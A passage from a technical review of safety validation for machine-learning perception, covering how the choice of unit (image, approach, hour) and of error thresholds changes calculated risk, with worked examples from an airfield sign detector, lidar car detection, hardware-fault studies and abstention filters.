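*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) cites an annex of ISO 21448 for calculating the rate of hazardous behaviour as the rate of encounters multiplied by the probability of failure in each. With 20 encounters an hour and a failure probability of 0.0001 in each, the vehicle behaves hazardously 0.002 times an hour, or once in 500 hours. Engineers can estimate the two factors separately, for example from traffic records and from tests. If each estimate is an upper bound with 97.5% confidence, their product is an upper bound on the rate of hazardous behaviour with at least 95% confidence.

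The factors do not always carry over from one system to the next. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting a conditional probability measured on an earlier version of the system. The vehicle can also influence its encounter rate, since a car that keeps more distance gets into fewer situations where a missed detection matters.

### From a flight to a single image

Pai works in the opposite direction, from a safety objective for an aircraft to a limit on misses per image. The airfield sign detector is part of an emergency braking system, but Pai considers only the system's alert. Pilots should still see each No Entry sign themselves, so a missing alert is only a minor failure condition. An earlier safety assessment of the same system allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the learned component misses. An average flight passes two such signs, so the assessment halved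 this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, the budget in Pai's fault tree.

Pai calls the result a limit per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it a limit per sign. If it applied to a whole taxi operation with two signs, the limit for each sign would have to be 10⁻⁴.

The component has 12 images in which to find each sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 m/s, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector must work from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. At about ten images a second, that is 12 images.

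Post-processing confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, the binomial formula gives

Pr(at least 7 misses) = Σ from i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to place i misses among 12 images, for example 792 for seven misses. The rest of each term is the probability of any one such arrangement. With p = 0.1, the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The sum reaches the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, and Pai specifies 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, a flight with two signs has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, so this value meets the objective whether the objective applies to a sign or to a taxi operation.

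The limit on miss probability depends heavily on the confirmation rule. In Pai's calculations, it is about 0.177 if five detections are enough, but only 0.087 if seven are required. The earlier assessment required five and used the Poisson distribution rather than the binomial, which gave a limit of 0.19. Under the binomial formula, a miss probability of 0.19 with five required detections gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, twice the objective.

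A lenient rule can also produce more false alarms, which this calculation leaves out because Pai considers only missed signs. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) reports this trade-off for a system that watches for other aircraft. When the system raised an alarm after 16 sequential frames with a detection, it produced 48 false alarms an hour. When it required 31 frames, it produced none, but it recognised real aircraft later, when they were closer.

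### When misses cluster

The binomial formula assumes that the model's errors on the 12 images are independent and equally likely. But images from one approach show the same sign in the same light from slightly different distances, so a model that misses the sign in one image is likely to miss it in the next. Pai acknowledges this and defends the formula with two arguments.

One option is to use the formula only to set requirements, which testers must then verify on real image sequences, with all their correlations. This is reasonable because designers need a target for the model before they have a finished component to test, and the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign remains a requirement in its own right. However, directly testing that limit would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure to support it with 95% confidence.

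Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst, a model that is always wrong. Pai concludes that a component that verifiably meets requirements derived from random misses should meet the safety objective. This does not follow for the per-image requirement. As with Hawkins's stop signs, a model that missed every image of one sign in ten and no others would pass, with an average miss rate of exactly 0.1, but the pilots would get no alert at those signs.

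Less extreme clustering of misses is also a serious problem. If the model misses 55% of images in one approach out of ten, perhaps because of low sun, and 5% in the others, its average miss rate is still 10%.

| Unit | Failure probability if misses are independent | Failure probability if one approach in ten is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Approach to a sign | 0.00005 | 0.053 |
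| Flight with two signs | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| Flight hour, averaged over a four-hour flight | 0.000025 | 0.026 |

The failure probability per approach is now about a thousand times higher and more than 250 times the objective. The two cases would look the same in a test report that gave only the miss rate per image.

The beta-binomial distribution lets an analyst vary the clustering of misses gradually. It assumes that each approach has its own miss rate, drawn at random around the average. Betschinske and colleagues mention it as a way to model sensors whose errors depend on each other, and it works equally well for images of the same sign. With an average miss rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.01 between images from the same approach, the probability of at least 7 misses in 12 is 0.00018, just below Pai's objective. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.008, forty times the objective. The margin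 between 0.124 and 0.1 therefore allows for only a very slight correlation, far less than one would expect between images taken a tenth of a second apart.

Another of Pai's requirements comes closer to limiting clusters of misses. It caps the share of misses in a set of 12 images at 0.187, which allows at most two. Applied to every approach, this would rule out long series of misses. But a model that misses independently at a rate of 0.1, as the formula assumes, would exceed the cap in 11% of approaches, so the cap works better as a warning sign than as a limit.

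Clustering also affects how much test data is needed. Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images to check the miss rate per image. Taking 12 images from each approach would reduce this to about 2,200 approaches, but the images would not be independent. Testers can avoid this problem by treating each recorded sequence as one independent unit. However, even if all 2,200 approaches succeeded, they would support a failure probability no lower than about 0.0014 per sign, which is seven times the objective.

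Pai's defence therefore holds for the limit of 0.1 as a design target, but it does not justify putting 5 × 10⁻⁵ into a fault tree. To enter a figure there, an analyst needs failures counted per approach, or at least a measured correlation.

### How long the misses last

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how clustered misses affect a vehicle's driving. They ran Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator and had the vehicle follow another car to a red light. A simple error model replaced Apollo's perception and switched at random between detecting the car ahead and missing it. They varied how often the model detected the car and the average length of each spell, up to ten seconds.

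Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the vehicle could avoid a collision if every gap was short enough. The 75% figure comes from an old version of one driving program at three speeds, so other vehicles will have a different threshold. The importance of gap length, however, follows from how braking works.

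Short gaps can also cause harm. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the track and treated the same person as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path and did not brake. In the first scenario, the car ahead was already in the vehicle's path, so its speed mattered less. A limit on gap length would suit that scenario, but the pedestrian scenario needs a limit on how often the track breaks.

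In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues calculate such a limit for a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h, and its lidar detector, PointPillars, processes ten frames a second. A tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive missed detections. In simulation, losing the car for another 0.48 seconds made a collision unavoidable in the worst case. That is five more frames, so it takes at least 14 consecutive misses to cause a crash. The paper's "hazardous misperception patterns" resemble the hazardous error patterns that Czarnecki and Kuwajima later proposed adding to ISO 21448.

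If a detector has a miss rate of 0.1 and misses are independent between frames, a run of misses that has just begun has a probability of 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million, of reaching nine frames. Long runs are far more likely if misses still make up 10% of frames but come in runs that last five frames on average. In a two-state model like the one Piazzoni and colleagues used, each miss then has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, and 17% of runs reach nine frames.

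Salay and colleagues nevertheless assume independent misses. They tested the detector on frames with a car directly ahead. It missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. With a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence, these rates became 6.7% and 11.0%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, and the binomial formula gives the probability of at least 14 misses among them:

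| Scene | Miss rate per frame, with margin | Failure probability per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.067 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 0.110 | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Weighted total | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they contribute almost 90% of the total because the sample is small. Three misses in 67 frames leave a wide margin of error, and the binomial formula magnifies it. More test frames from crowded scenes would probably lower this estimate more than a better detector would.

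The last step shows how the choice of unit can make a risk look small. Salay and colleagues multiply the result by 0.0022, the share of moments at which such an approach ends, to get a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second. They assume a stopped car every 500 metres, which means 80 approaches an hour at 40 km/h. Expressed per hour, the same risk is 0.008 collisions, or one every 125 hours. This is an upper bound based on several pessimistic assumptions, including that any 14 misses cause a crash, though two separate groups of nine would do no harm.

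The assumption that misses in different frames are independent is optimistic, and it may outweigh the pessimistic assumptions. Salay and colleagues concede that it does not hold for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of this kind, the failure probability per approach would be at least 0.001, ten times the calculated bound, even though the average miss rate per frame would rise by only 0.001. Salay and colleagues suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. They also observe that the cause of a miss matters, since rain may disturb each frame separately, but a surface that reflects lidar poorly stays the same throughout the approach.

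*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the stopped-car case and its tracker with a camera-based detector. It omits the step from frames to encounters and counts every missed car in the relevant part of the image as a hazard. The result is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ in the same unit, about 2,300 times higher.

Most of the difference comes from the miss rate used, 0.23 per frame including margins, rather than from the missing step. With that rate, the formula for 14 misses in 55 frames gives a failure probability of about 0.4 per approach. Because 14 misses are about a quarter of all frames, a tracker helps a lot when the detector misses 5% of frames but hardly at all when it misses nearly a quarter. Treating each missed frame as a failure is therefore not always the cautious choice.

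Few researchers measure the correlation between misses directly, though some recent work reports related figures. *Following the Flow* (2026) turns each target's frames into a sequence of hits and misses and reports the average length of unbroken detection and the longest run of misses. The targets are small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness. The proposed detector had longer unbroken detections and fewer long runs of misses than the methods it was compared with. Both figures are easy to compute from any labelled video, and the longest run of misses can be compared directly with the number of misses a tracker can bridge.

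*TRIM* (2026) offers indirect evidence from lidar that a detector's misses have some structure in time. It describes a monitor that uses the detector's internal activations to predict when it is missing an object. Such monitors usually examine one frame at a time. Using several frames reduced the monitor's false alarm rate from 0.826 to 0.774 when it was set to catch 95% of misses. This improvement is small and could also come from averaging out noise across frames. It does not provide a correlation that an analyst could enter in a risk model.

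### From perception errors to collisions

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) connects perception errors with the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. The model multiplies the rate of severe perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. The MTBF is one divided by the result. In drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, vehicles were in such a situation 19.9% of the time.

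To estimate the error rate, they ran PointPillars on 1.4 hours (25,200 frames) of recordings from the carmaker-independent Lyft dataset. They found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a new error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "errors/second"). The resulting MTBF is 1,523 seconds, about 25 minutes.

Counting the three misses as three errors would raise the MTBF to about 2.4 hours. Neither figure predicts how a real vehicle would perform, because the recordings do not come from motorways, the detector is an academic one working alone, and the researchers assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. Three events are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.4-hour figure is 0.6 to 8.8 hours.

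Oboril and colleagues recognised that a per-frame error rate ignores how long each miss lasts, and planned to add duration to their model later. In 1,000 frames, one miss that lasts 500 frames and 100 misses that last five frames each both give an error rate of 0.5, although the danger is very different. An analyst cannot use a rate of missed frames as a rate of events without accounting for duration.

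The model is more useful for calculating the permitted rate of severe errors from a target MTBF. For an MTBF of 100,000 hours, close to their estimate for severe accidents among human drivers on German motorways, severe errors may occur at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once in 20,000 hours. This assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Spray from a lorry just ahead breaks that assumption, because it hides the lorry when detecting it matters most.

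The model also excludes planning errors, assuming that formal driving rules prevent them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) includes them, with failure rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for the driving policy after a correct and timely detection. In that model, the policy contributes most of the risk when perception failures are rare, because correct detections are much more common. This result depends on the chosen parameters, but a fault tree should still have separate events for a missed hazard and for a wrong response to a detected one.

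Not every hazardous behaviour causes harm, so the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour is higher than the tolerable rate of harm. Betschinske and colleagues calculate it by dividing the acceptable rate of harm by three conditional probabilities. For unnecessary braking, suppose another car follows closely in 10% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 20% of the collisions cause injury. The vehicle could then brake unnecessarily 500 times as often as the acceptable rate of injuries. A road test of this rate usually relies on the Poisson distribution, which requires the events to be independent. Testers should therefore count a false detection that lasts 20 frames as one event.

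### Matching the unit to the hazard

A suitable unit of demand is the smallest one that contains everything needed to decide whether the vehicle behaved hazardously. A single frame is rarely enough, because the tracker and the brakes both respond over many frames.

| Hazard | Unit | What counts as one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a stopped car | Encounter | A gap in detection too long for the vehicle to stop in time |
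| Collision with a crossing pedestrian | Encounter | No detection in time, or a track that breaks too often to estimate speed |
| Missed sign | Approach to the sign | No confirmation while there is still time to react |
| Unnecessary braking | Hour or kilometre | One braking event, however many false frames caused it |
| Losing the car ahead while following it | Hour of following | One gap longer than the vehicle can tolerate |

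Following another car has no clear beginning or end, so it needs a rate per hour. Salay and colleagues left this kind of exposure for future work because their formula counts separate encounters.

ASTM F3442, the standard for small drones that Ghosh and colleagues used, has a unit that takes distance into account. At the range required for safe avoidance, the system must have a track of the other aircraft with a probability above 95%. Their system achieved this up to 700 metres, which leaves seven seconds to turn away at a closing speed of 100 m/s. That time cannot be calculated from a recall of 48% per image.

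Per-frame failure rates remain useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same recordings and for finding the conditions in which a model performs poorly. They also suit a component whose every output triggers an action, with no tracker or confirmation rule in between. For language-model agents, the closest equivalent to an encounter is the whole task, which may take hundreds of steps.

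## Dividing performance into accuracy bands

Once analysts have chosen a unit of demand, they can measure error rates and sort them into accuracy bands. The risk model treats each band as one reliability state. This process requires two cuts. An output-level cut determines whether a single output is wrong, for instance because a predicted box overlaps the true box too little. A rate-level cut determines whether an error rate counts as nominal, degraded or failed. Engineers call both cuts thresholds, so they are easy to confuse.

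Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 pedestrians in light fog. It draws a box that overlaps the true box by at least 0.5 for 930 of them, but by at least 0.7 for only 800. Its error rate is therefore 7% with an output-level cut of 0.5 and 20% with a cut of 0.7. If the risk model treats error rates from 1% to 10% as degraded and higher ones as failed, the detector is degraded with the first cut and failed with the second. Keeping the output-level cut at 0.5 but lowering the rate-level cut from 10% to 5% would also make the detector count as failed, even though the same boxes would count as correct.

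Moving the output-level cut changes the error rates and therefore the total risk. The rate-level cut only determines how demands are grouped, so moving it may or may not affect the result.

### How much overlap is enough

If a predicted box is the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, its overlap with the true box (intersection over union) is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a shift of up to a third of the width, and a threshold of 0.7 allows up to about 18%. These limits are 20 and 11 centimetres for a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide, and 60 and 32 centimetres for a car 1.8 metres wide.

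The same cut is thus much stricter for small objects. *3D-MOOD* (2025) reports this problem for three-dimensional boxes around household objects such as sinks and pictures. The box for a picture 3 centimetres thick fails a cut of 0.5 if it is more than a centimetre too far forward. So the paper adds a score that matches boxes by distance, scaled to the size of the object.

Driving benchmarks partly allow for size by setting a lower overlap threshold for smaller objects. According to *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024), the standard threshold is 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for cyclists and pedestrians. The effect of the threshold depends on the kinds of errors a detector makes. *Vision-based Lifting of 2D Object Detections for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a camera-based detector whose average precision exceeded 70% for cars at a threshold of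 0.5 and reached almost 50% for pedestrians at 0.3. For cyclists it stayed around 20% at every threshold, which suggests that the main problem was missed or false detections rather than badly placed boxes.

Some benchmarks use distance instead of overlap. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a correctly labelled box 1.5 metres from the object passes at the two loosest of four distance thresholds and fails at the two tightest. This is a partial failure, since the detector has recognised the object but not located it accurately. A score averaged over all four thresholds gives partial credit for the detection, but a vehicle that brakes 1.5 metres too late may still hit the object.

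Overlap also does not show whether a predicted box is too large or too small. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) proposes defining a pedestrian detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. An oversized box with an overlap of 0.6 can meet this definition, while a tight one with an overlap of 0.95 fails if it leaves out an arm. The oversized box is usually better for avoiding a collision.

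### Sorting error rates into bands

As an example of a rate-level cut, suppose a component's local error rate (the share of errors among demands under closely similar conditions) is log-uniform from 0.01% to 100%. Each of the four factors of ten in that range then holds 25% of demands. If error rates below 1% are nominal, those from 1% to 10% are degraded, and those above 10% are failed, the three bands hold 50%, 25% and 25% of demands.

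The mean of a log-uniform distribution between a and b is (b − a)/ln(b/a). Multiplying each band's mean error by its share gives its contribution to the overall error rate. The table compares an upper cut at 10% with one at 5%.

| Band | Share, cut at 10% | Mean error | Contribution | Share, cut at 5% | Mean error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 50% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 50% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
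| Degraded | 25% | 3.9% | 0.98% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0.43% |
| Failed | 25% | 39.1% | 9.77% | 32.5% | 31.7% | 10.31% |
| All | 100% | | 10.9% | 100% | | 10.9% |

Moving the cut raises the failed share from 25% to 32.5%. If the harm value for the failed state is fixed, the calculated risk from that state rises by 30%, although the component has not changed. The additional demands have error rates between 5% and 10%, but the model now assigns them a harm value meant for a band with a mean of 39%. If the analyst keeps the old mean errors as harm values for all three bands, the overall figure rises from 10.9% to 13.5%. Re-estimating the mean in each band brings it back to 10.9%. Keeping the old values is an easy mistake when one team records the harm of a failed detector in a hazard log and another team later adjusts the cut.

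A label can also change the risk by changing how the vehicle behaves. If the vehicle pulls over whenever its detector counts as failed, the lower cut makes it pull over on another 7.5% of demands.

Re-estimating each band's mean error rate is not enough when harm is not proportional to the error rate, as with the redundant detectors in fog. Suppose harm occurs only if two such components err on the same demand, and their errors are independent at any given local error rate. The probability of harm is then the square of the local error rate, and this square averages 5.4% over all demands. Using the square of each band's mean instead underestimates that average, giving 3.9% with the cut at 10% and 3.3% with the cut at 5%. An additional cut at 30%, within the failed band, raises the estimate to 4.9%. Finer bands below 10% would hardly help, since demands with error rates in that range account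 for only about 1% of this risk.

A confirmation rule can make the failure probability rise much more steeply with the miss rate. Pai's airfield sign detector fails on an approach if the model misses the sign in at least 7 of 12 images. If misses are independent, doubling the miss rate from 5% to 10% makes failure about a hundred times more likely. Failure is more than six million times as likely at the top of the degraded band (10%) as at the bottom (1%), so a single failure probability for the band would mostly reflect the demands near 10%.

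### When the state itself is uncertain

In the example so far, the analyst knows each local error rate, but in practice testers have to estimate it. If a component makes 9 errors in 100 trials under one set of conditions, the estimate of 9% puts it in the degraded band. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%, so the component could also belong in the failed band.

Even a component with a true error rate of 9% would make more than 10 errors in about 29% of such tests, and testers would then class it as failed. They would need about 3,100 trials for the whole interval around an estimate of 9% to lie below 10%. That is a lot for a rare condition such as dense fog at night, and a true rate of 9.5% would require roughly four times as many. In the worked example, this problem affects the 15% of demands that have local error rates between 4% and 16%.

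The analyst can include this uncertainty in the risk model by giving each state a probability. If the log-uniform distribution describes what the analyst believed before the test, then after 9 errors in 100 trials Bayes' rule gives a 68% probability that the component is degraded and a 32% probability that it has failed. These probabilities are more useful than a firm label, particularly if the two states have very different consequences, but they depend on the starting distribution. If the analyst had instead considered every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test, the probability of the failed state would be 44%.

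### Corrupted outputs after hardware faults

Researchers who study hardware faults in neural networks have long had to define a wrong output. They flip bits in a model's stored numbers or intermediate results, imitating the effect of radiation, and count how often the output is wrong. A silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong output that comes without warning. In an ordinary program, any difference from the fault-free output counts as an SDC. That test would be too strict for a neural network, which can produce slightly different scores and still give the same answer.

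Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, defined four criteria for image classifiers:

| Criterion | When the output counts as corrupted |
|---|---|
| SDC-1 | The top-ranked class differs from the fault-free one |
| SDC-5 | The top-ranked class was not among the fault-free top five |
| SDC-10% | The confidence score of the top class changes by more than 10% |
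| SDC-20% | The confidence score of the top class changes by more than 20% |

The four rates were similar for three networks that sort images into 1,000 classes. When a fault changed the winning class, the new winner usually came from outside the original top five and had a very different score. The rates differed widely for a smaller network with ten classes. A wrong winner was still likely to be among the original top five, so the SDC-5 rate was low, while the two rates based on confidence were high.

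Li and colleagues calculate the hardware failure rate by multiplying the raw rate of bit flips by the size of each circuit and by its SDC probability, so a criterion that halves this probability also halves the calculated rate. They compare the result with a limit of 10 failures per billion hours for the whole chip. They used SDC-1 as the main criterion in 2017 and kept it in a retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025). SDC-1 is reasonable for a classifier whose top answer goes straight to the next stage, but it treats mistaking a lorry for a bus the same as mistaking it for a bird.

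A continuous output has no winning class to compare, so failure has to be defined by the size of the error. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) tested networks that steer a car and counted a silent data corruption (SDC) when the steering angle was off by more than 15, 30, 60 or 120 degrees. One network, protected by a filter that limits extreme internal values, had an SDC rate of 7.35% averaged over the four thresholds but 4.01% at 120 degrees. The other three thresholds averaged about 8.5%, about twice the 120-degree rate.

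Object detectors add a choice of accuracy measure, because one image can contain many correct and incorrect boxes. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, compared average precision with the share of images in which a fault changed the number of missed or false objects, and the two measures conflicted. In the YOLOv3 detector, single bit flips in the weights cut average precision from 89.4% to 34.4% but corrupted only about 3% of images. Average precision fell so far because it ranks the boxes from all images together by confidence, and the faults had filled the corrupted images with false boxes at very high confidence. In Faster R-CNN, weight faults barely changed average precision, yet they corrupted 1.5% to 1.8% of images and removed a substantial share of the correct detections in those images. *Global Clipper* (2024) uses the image-level measure because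 false objects with low confidence can leave average precision unchanged.

Qutub and colleagues also varied how severe a corruption had to be to count. They simulated permanent faults during a short video and looked for false objects that persisted over many frames. When false objects of any size counted, 1.8% of faults in the intermediate results and 3% of faults in the weights caused one. When the false objects had to cover more than 15% of the image, the rate for faults in the intermediate results halved to 0.9%, but the rate for weight faults fell only to 2.9%. Weight faults typically produced false objects that covered most of the image, so very few were near the threshold. The position of a threshold matters most when many outcomes lie close to it, which also explains the difference between the classifiers with 10 and 1,000 classes.

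Defining accuracy bands also requires choosing a baseline. The image-level measure counts any change from the fault-free output, even one that corrects an error. In studies of language models, researchers often measure the fall in accuracy, so accidental improvements cancel some of the damage. On a 100-question test, faults that turn five correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct lower accuracy by two points, although they affect eight answers. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that single bit flips lowered accuracy by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks such as writing code. Where a model was already close to guessing, the faults had little measurable effect. Random answers stay about equally accurate after random changes, so this result does not show that the model was robust.

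*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted corrupted answers into types, from faulty reasoning to meaningless strings of characters. On mathematics problems, the mix shifted gradually as bit errors became more frequent. On programming tasks, faulty reasoning dominated up to a rate of one flipped bit in a billion, and beyond that every corrupted answer was meaningless text. An abrupt change like this is a natural place for a boundary between bands, but the mathematics results show no such change.

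### Three ways to set a cut

Most of the cutoffs in these studies are round numbers. An analyst can often choose better ones by working backwards from physical consequences. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a car's software must enlarge a predicted box to guarantee that it covers the whole object, assuming only that the overlap is at least α.

In the worst case, the predicted box has the right height and lines up with one side of the object but covers only a fraction α of its width l. Its half-width is αl/2. Because the box grows outwards from its own centre, this half-width has to increase by the uncovered distance, (1 − α)l, to reach the far side. The enlargement factor is therefore

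k = (αl/2 + (1 − α)l) / (αl/2) = (2 − α)/α

Schuster and colleagues prove that no other position requires more. They also used a YOLOv5 detector to measure the factor needed for the width of cars in simulated street scenes.

| Minimum overlap | Worst-case factor | Largest measured | Mean measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

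Most boxes needed little or no enlargement, but a few needed a lot. At a minimum overlap of 0.5, even enlarging by a factor of 1.78, six standard deviations above the mean, would not have been enough for the worst box in the data. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution would have considered such a box practically impossible.

Conversely, if the software can enlarge boxes by at most a factor k, the overlap must be at least 2/(1 + k). For example, a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of free space on either side. Enlarging its box threefold, as a cut of 0.5 requires, would extend the box almost a metre into the next lane, and the vehicle might brake for traffic that is not in its way. To keep the enlarged box inside the lane, k can be at most 1.94, so the overlap must be at least 0.68. The lane width therefore gives a reason for using a threshold close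 to the customary 0.7 for cars.

The safety margin that the planning software already keeps can replace some of the enlargement. With a margin of 50 centimetres on each side and a minimum overlap of 0.5, the required factor only falls from 3 to 2.87, because Schuster and colleagues allow for a seven-metre car standing across the road. At an overlap of 0.9, a margin of 82 centimetres is enough without any enlargement. The guarantee covers only objects that the detector has found with the required overlap, so the analyst still needs a separate failure probability for the rest. It also applies to two-dimensional boxes in the camera image and does not cover errors in distance.

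Physical reasoning would improve the steering cuts as well. The angles must refer to the steering wheel, since a car's front wheels cannot turn by 120 degrees. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, an error of 15 degrees turns the front wheels by one degree. If the error lasts a second, the car moves sideways by about 8 centimetres at 18 km/h and by almost 3 metres at 108 km/h. A limit on sideways movement could suit both speeds, which no single cut in degrees can do.

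A risk budget is a better basis for rate-level cuts. For the log-uniform component, suppose the budget limits the average error rate during use to 1%, and the system can stop relying on the component when its local error rate is too high. The highest acceptable local error rate is then 6.5%, and the component is unavailable for 30% of demands. A budget of 0.1% would lower the cut to 0.37% and make the component unavailable for 61% of demands. These results are valid only for one operational profile, and the system needs some way to determine the component's local error rate.

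Setting limits by convention takes the least work and lets researchers compare detectors from different laboratories. These are good reasons to use overlap thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 in a benchmark, but not in a risk model. The same applies to round limits, such as the 0.90 average precision in Hawkins's stop-sign use case, and to pass marks for graded text.

Analysts can also use data to set the boundaries between bands. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) does this for hardware faults, where the effect of flipping a bit depends on the number stored. A regression tree, which repeatedly splits data at the points where the outcome changes most, divides the stored numbers into at most about 15 intervals. The method then tests more faults in intervals that are common or hard to predict and weights the results by how often each interval occurs. This needed up to 72 times fewer tests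 than an earlier method for the same target precision. Because of the weighting, the boundaries affect how many tests are needed but not the failure rate being estimated, just as re-estimating the means preserved the 10.9% above. The same approach could divide visibility or distance into bands for a detector, though it would not show which bands are acceptable.

### Sweeps, intervals and response curves

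When there is no compelling reason for a particular cut, the analyst can vary it and check how the failed share changes. In the worked example, upper cuts of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% give failed shares of 17.5%, 25%, 32.5% and 40%. Each halving adds 7.5 percentage points, so the results give no reason to prefer one of these cuts. If most demands had error rates below 0.5% and the rest were above 40%, every cut in this range would give the same failed share.

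A flat result should be checked, because it may come from the metric. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, raising the minimum score for a detection from 0.05 to 0.50 removed six out of seven detections but lowered mean average precision by only 0.044. According to the paper, average precision ranks detections by score, so many low-scoring detections barely lower it. Those extra detections could matter a great deal to a car that brakes for each of them. A sweep for a risk model should therefore track the final risk estimate, updating the means and harm values at every step.

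A confidence interval shows how far an error rate might be off because of limited testing, but not whether the definition of an error is right. A million trials would give a very precise error rate at an overlap threshold of 0.5 without showing that 0.5 was the right requirement. An analyst who is unsure about both the error rate and the threshold needs a confidence interval at each of several thresholds.

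The most informative option is to keep a continuous response curve, for example of error rate against distance or visibility, and to introduce cuts only where the system has to make a choice. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, fit such a curve to detections of a car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in clear weather and artificial rain. Their quality score is the overlap multiplied by the detector's confidence. They then define the reliable range as the greatest distance at which

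Pr(quality score > output-level cut) > probability cut

The probability cut is a rate-level cut, since requiring a 90% chance of a good output means tolerating a 10% error rate. Users can change either cut without repeating the tests because the curve remains available.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for emergency braking because missing a pedestrian would be so serious. This makes sense as a rule for when to brake, since the car would react to weaker evidence. But using the lower threshold to define reliable detection makes the definition less strict, so the same detector appears to have a longer range. Jiang and colleagues also rank detectors by their average range over many pairs of cuts. This average is convenient for comparing models, but for a particular vehicle the relevant range is the one at its own cuts.

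Jiang and colleagues' curve relies on the assumption that quality scores at a given distance follow a normal distribution. Suppose a detector scores 0.8 in 80% of images and 0 in the rest, because it sometimes misses the car completely. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread gives a 67% chance of a score above 0.5, but the true figure is 80%. Near the limit of a detector's range, where hits and misses are mixed, it would be safer to count the share of good outputs directly.

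A fault tree can use a response curve without any rate-level bands, because weighting the curve by the operational profile gives a single failure probability. An event tree still needs a few discrete states when the vehicle has only a few responses, such as driving on, slowing down or stopping. A rate-level cut is then best placed where the vehicle's response changes.

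## Confidence scores and abstention as state indicators

Sorting error rates into bands helps a moving vehicle only if it can detect which band currently applies. The most readily available signal is the confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that most classifiers and detectors attach to each output. A filter passes on outputs that score above a threshold and withholds the rest. Researchers call this abstention, rejection or selective prediction. Language models can also abstain by declining to answer. A risk model can treat "accepted" and "withheld" as states.

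A degraded state has to last over several demands, so a single withheld output is not enough to indicate one. A system can instead count withheld outputs over a window. If a filter normally withholds 10% of outputs, independently of each other, it will withhold 13 or more out of 50 in only about one window in 1,000. If the rate rises to 40%, it will withhold at least 13 in nearly 99% of windows. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so a real video system would need a longer window.

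### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a component produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a threshold accepts 9,000 outputs, of which 45 are wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,955 | 45 | 9,000 |
| Withheld | 845 | 155 | 1,000 |
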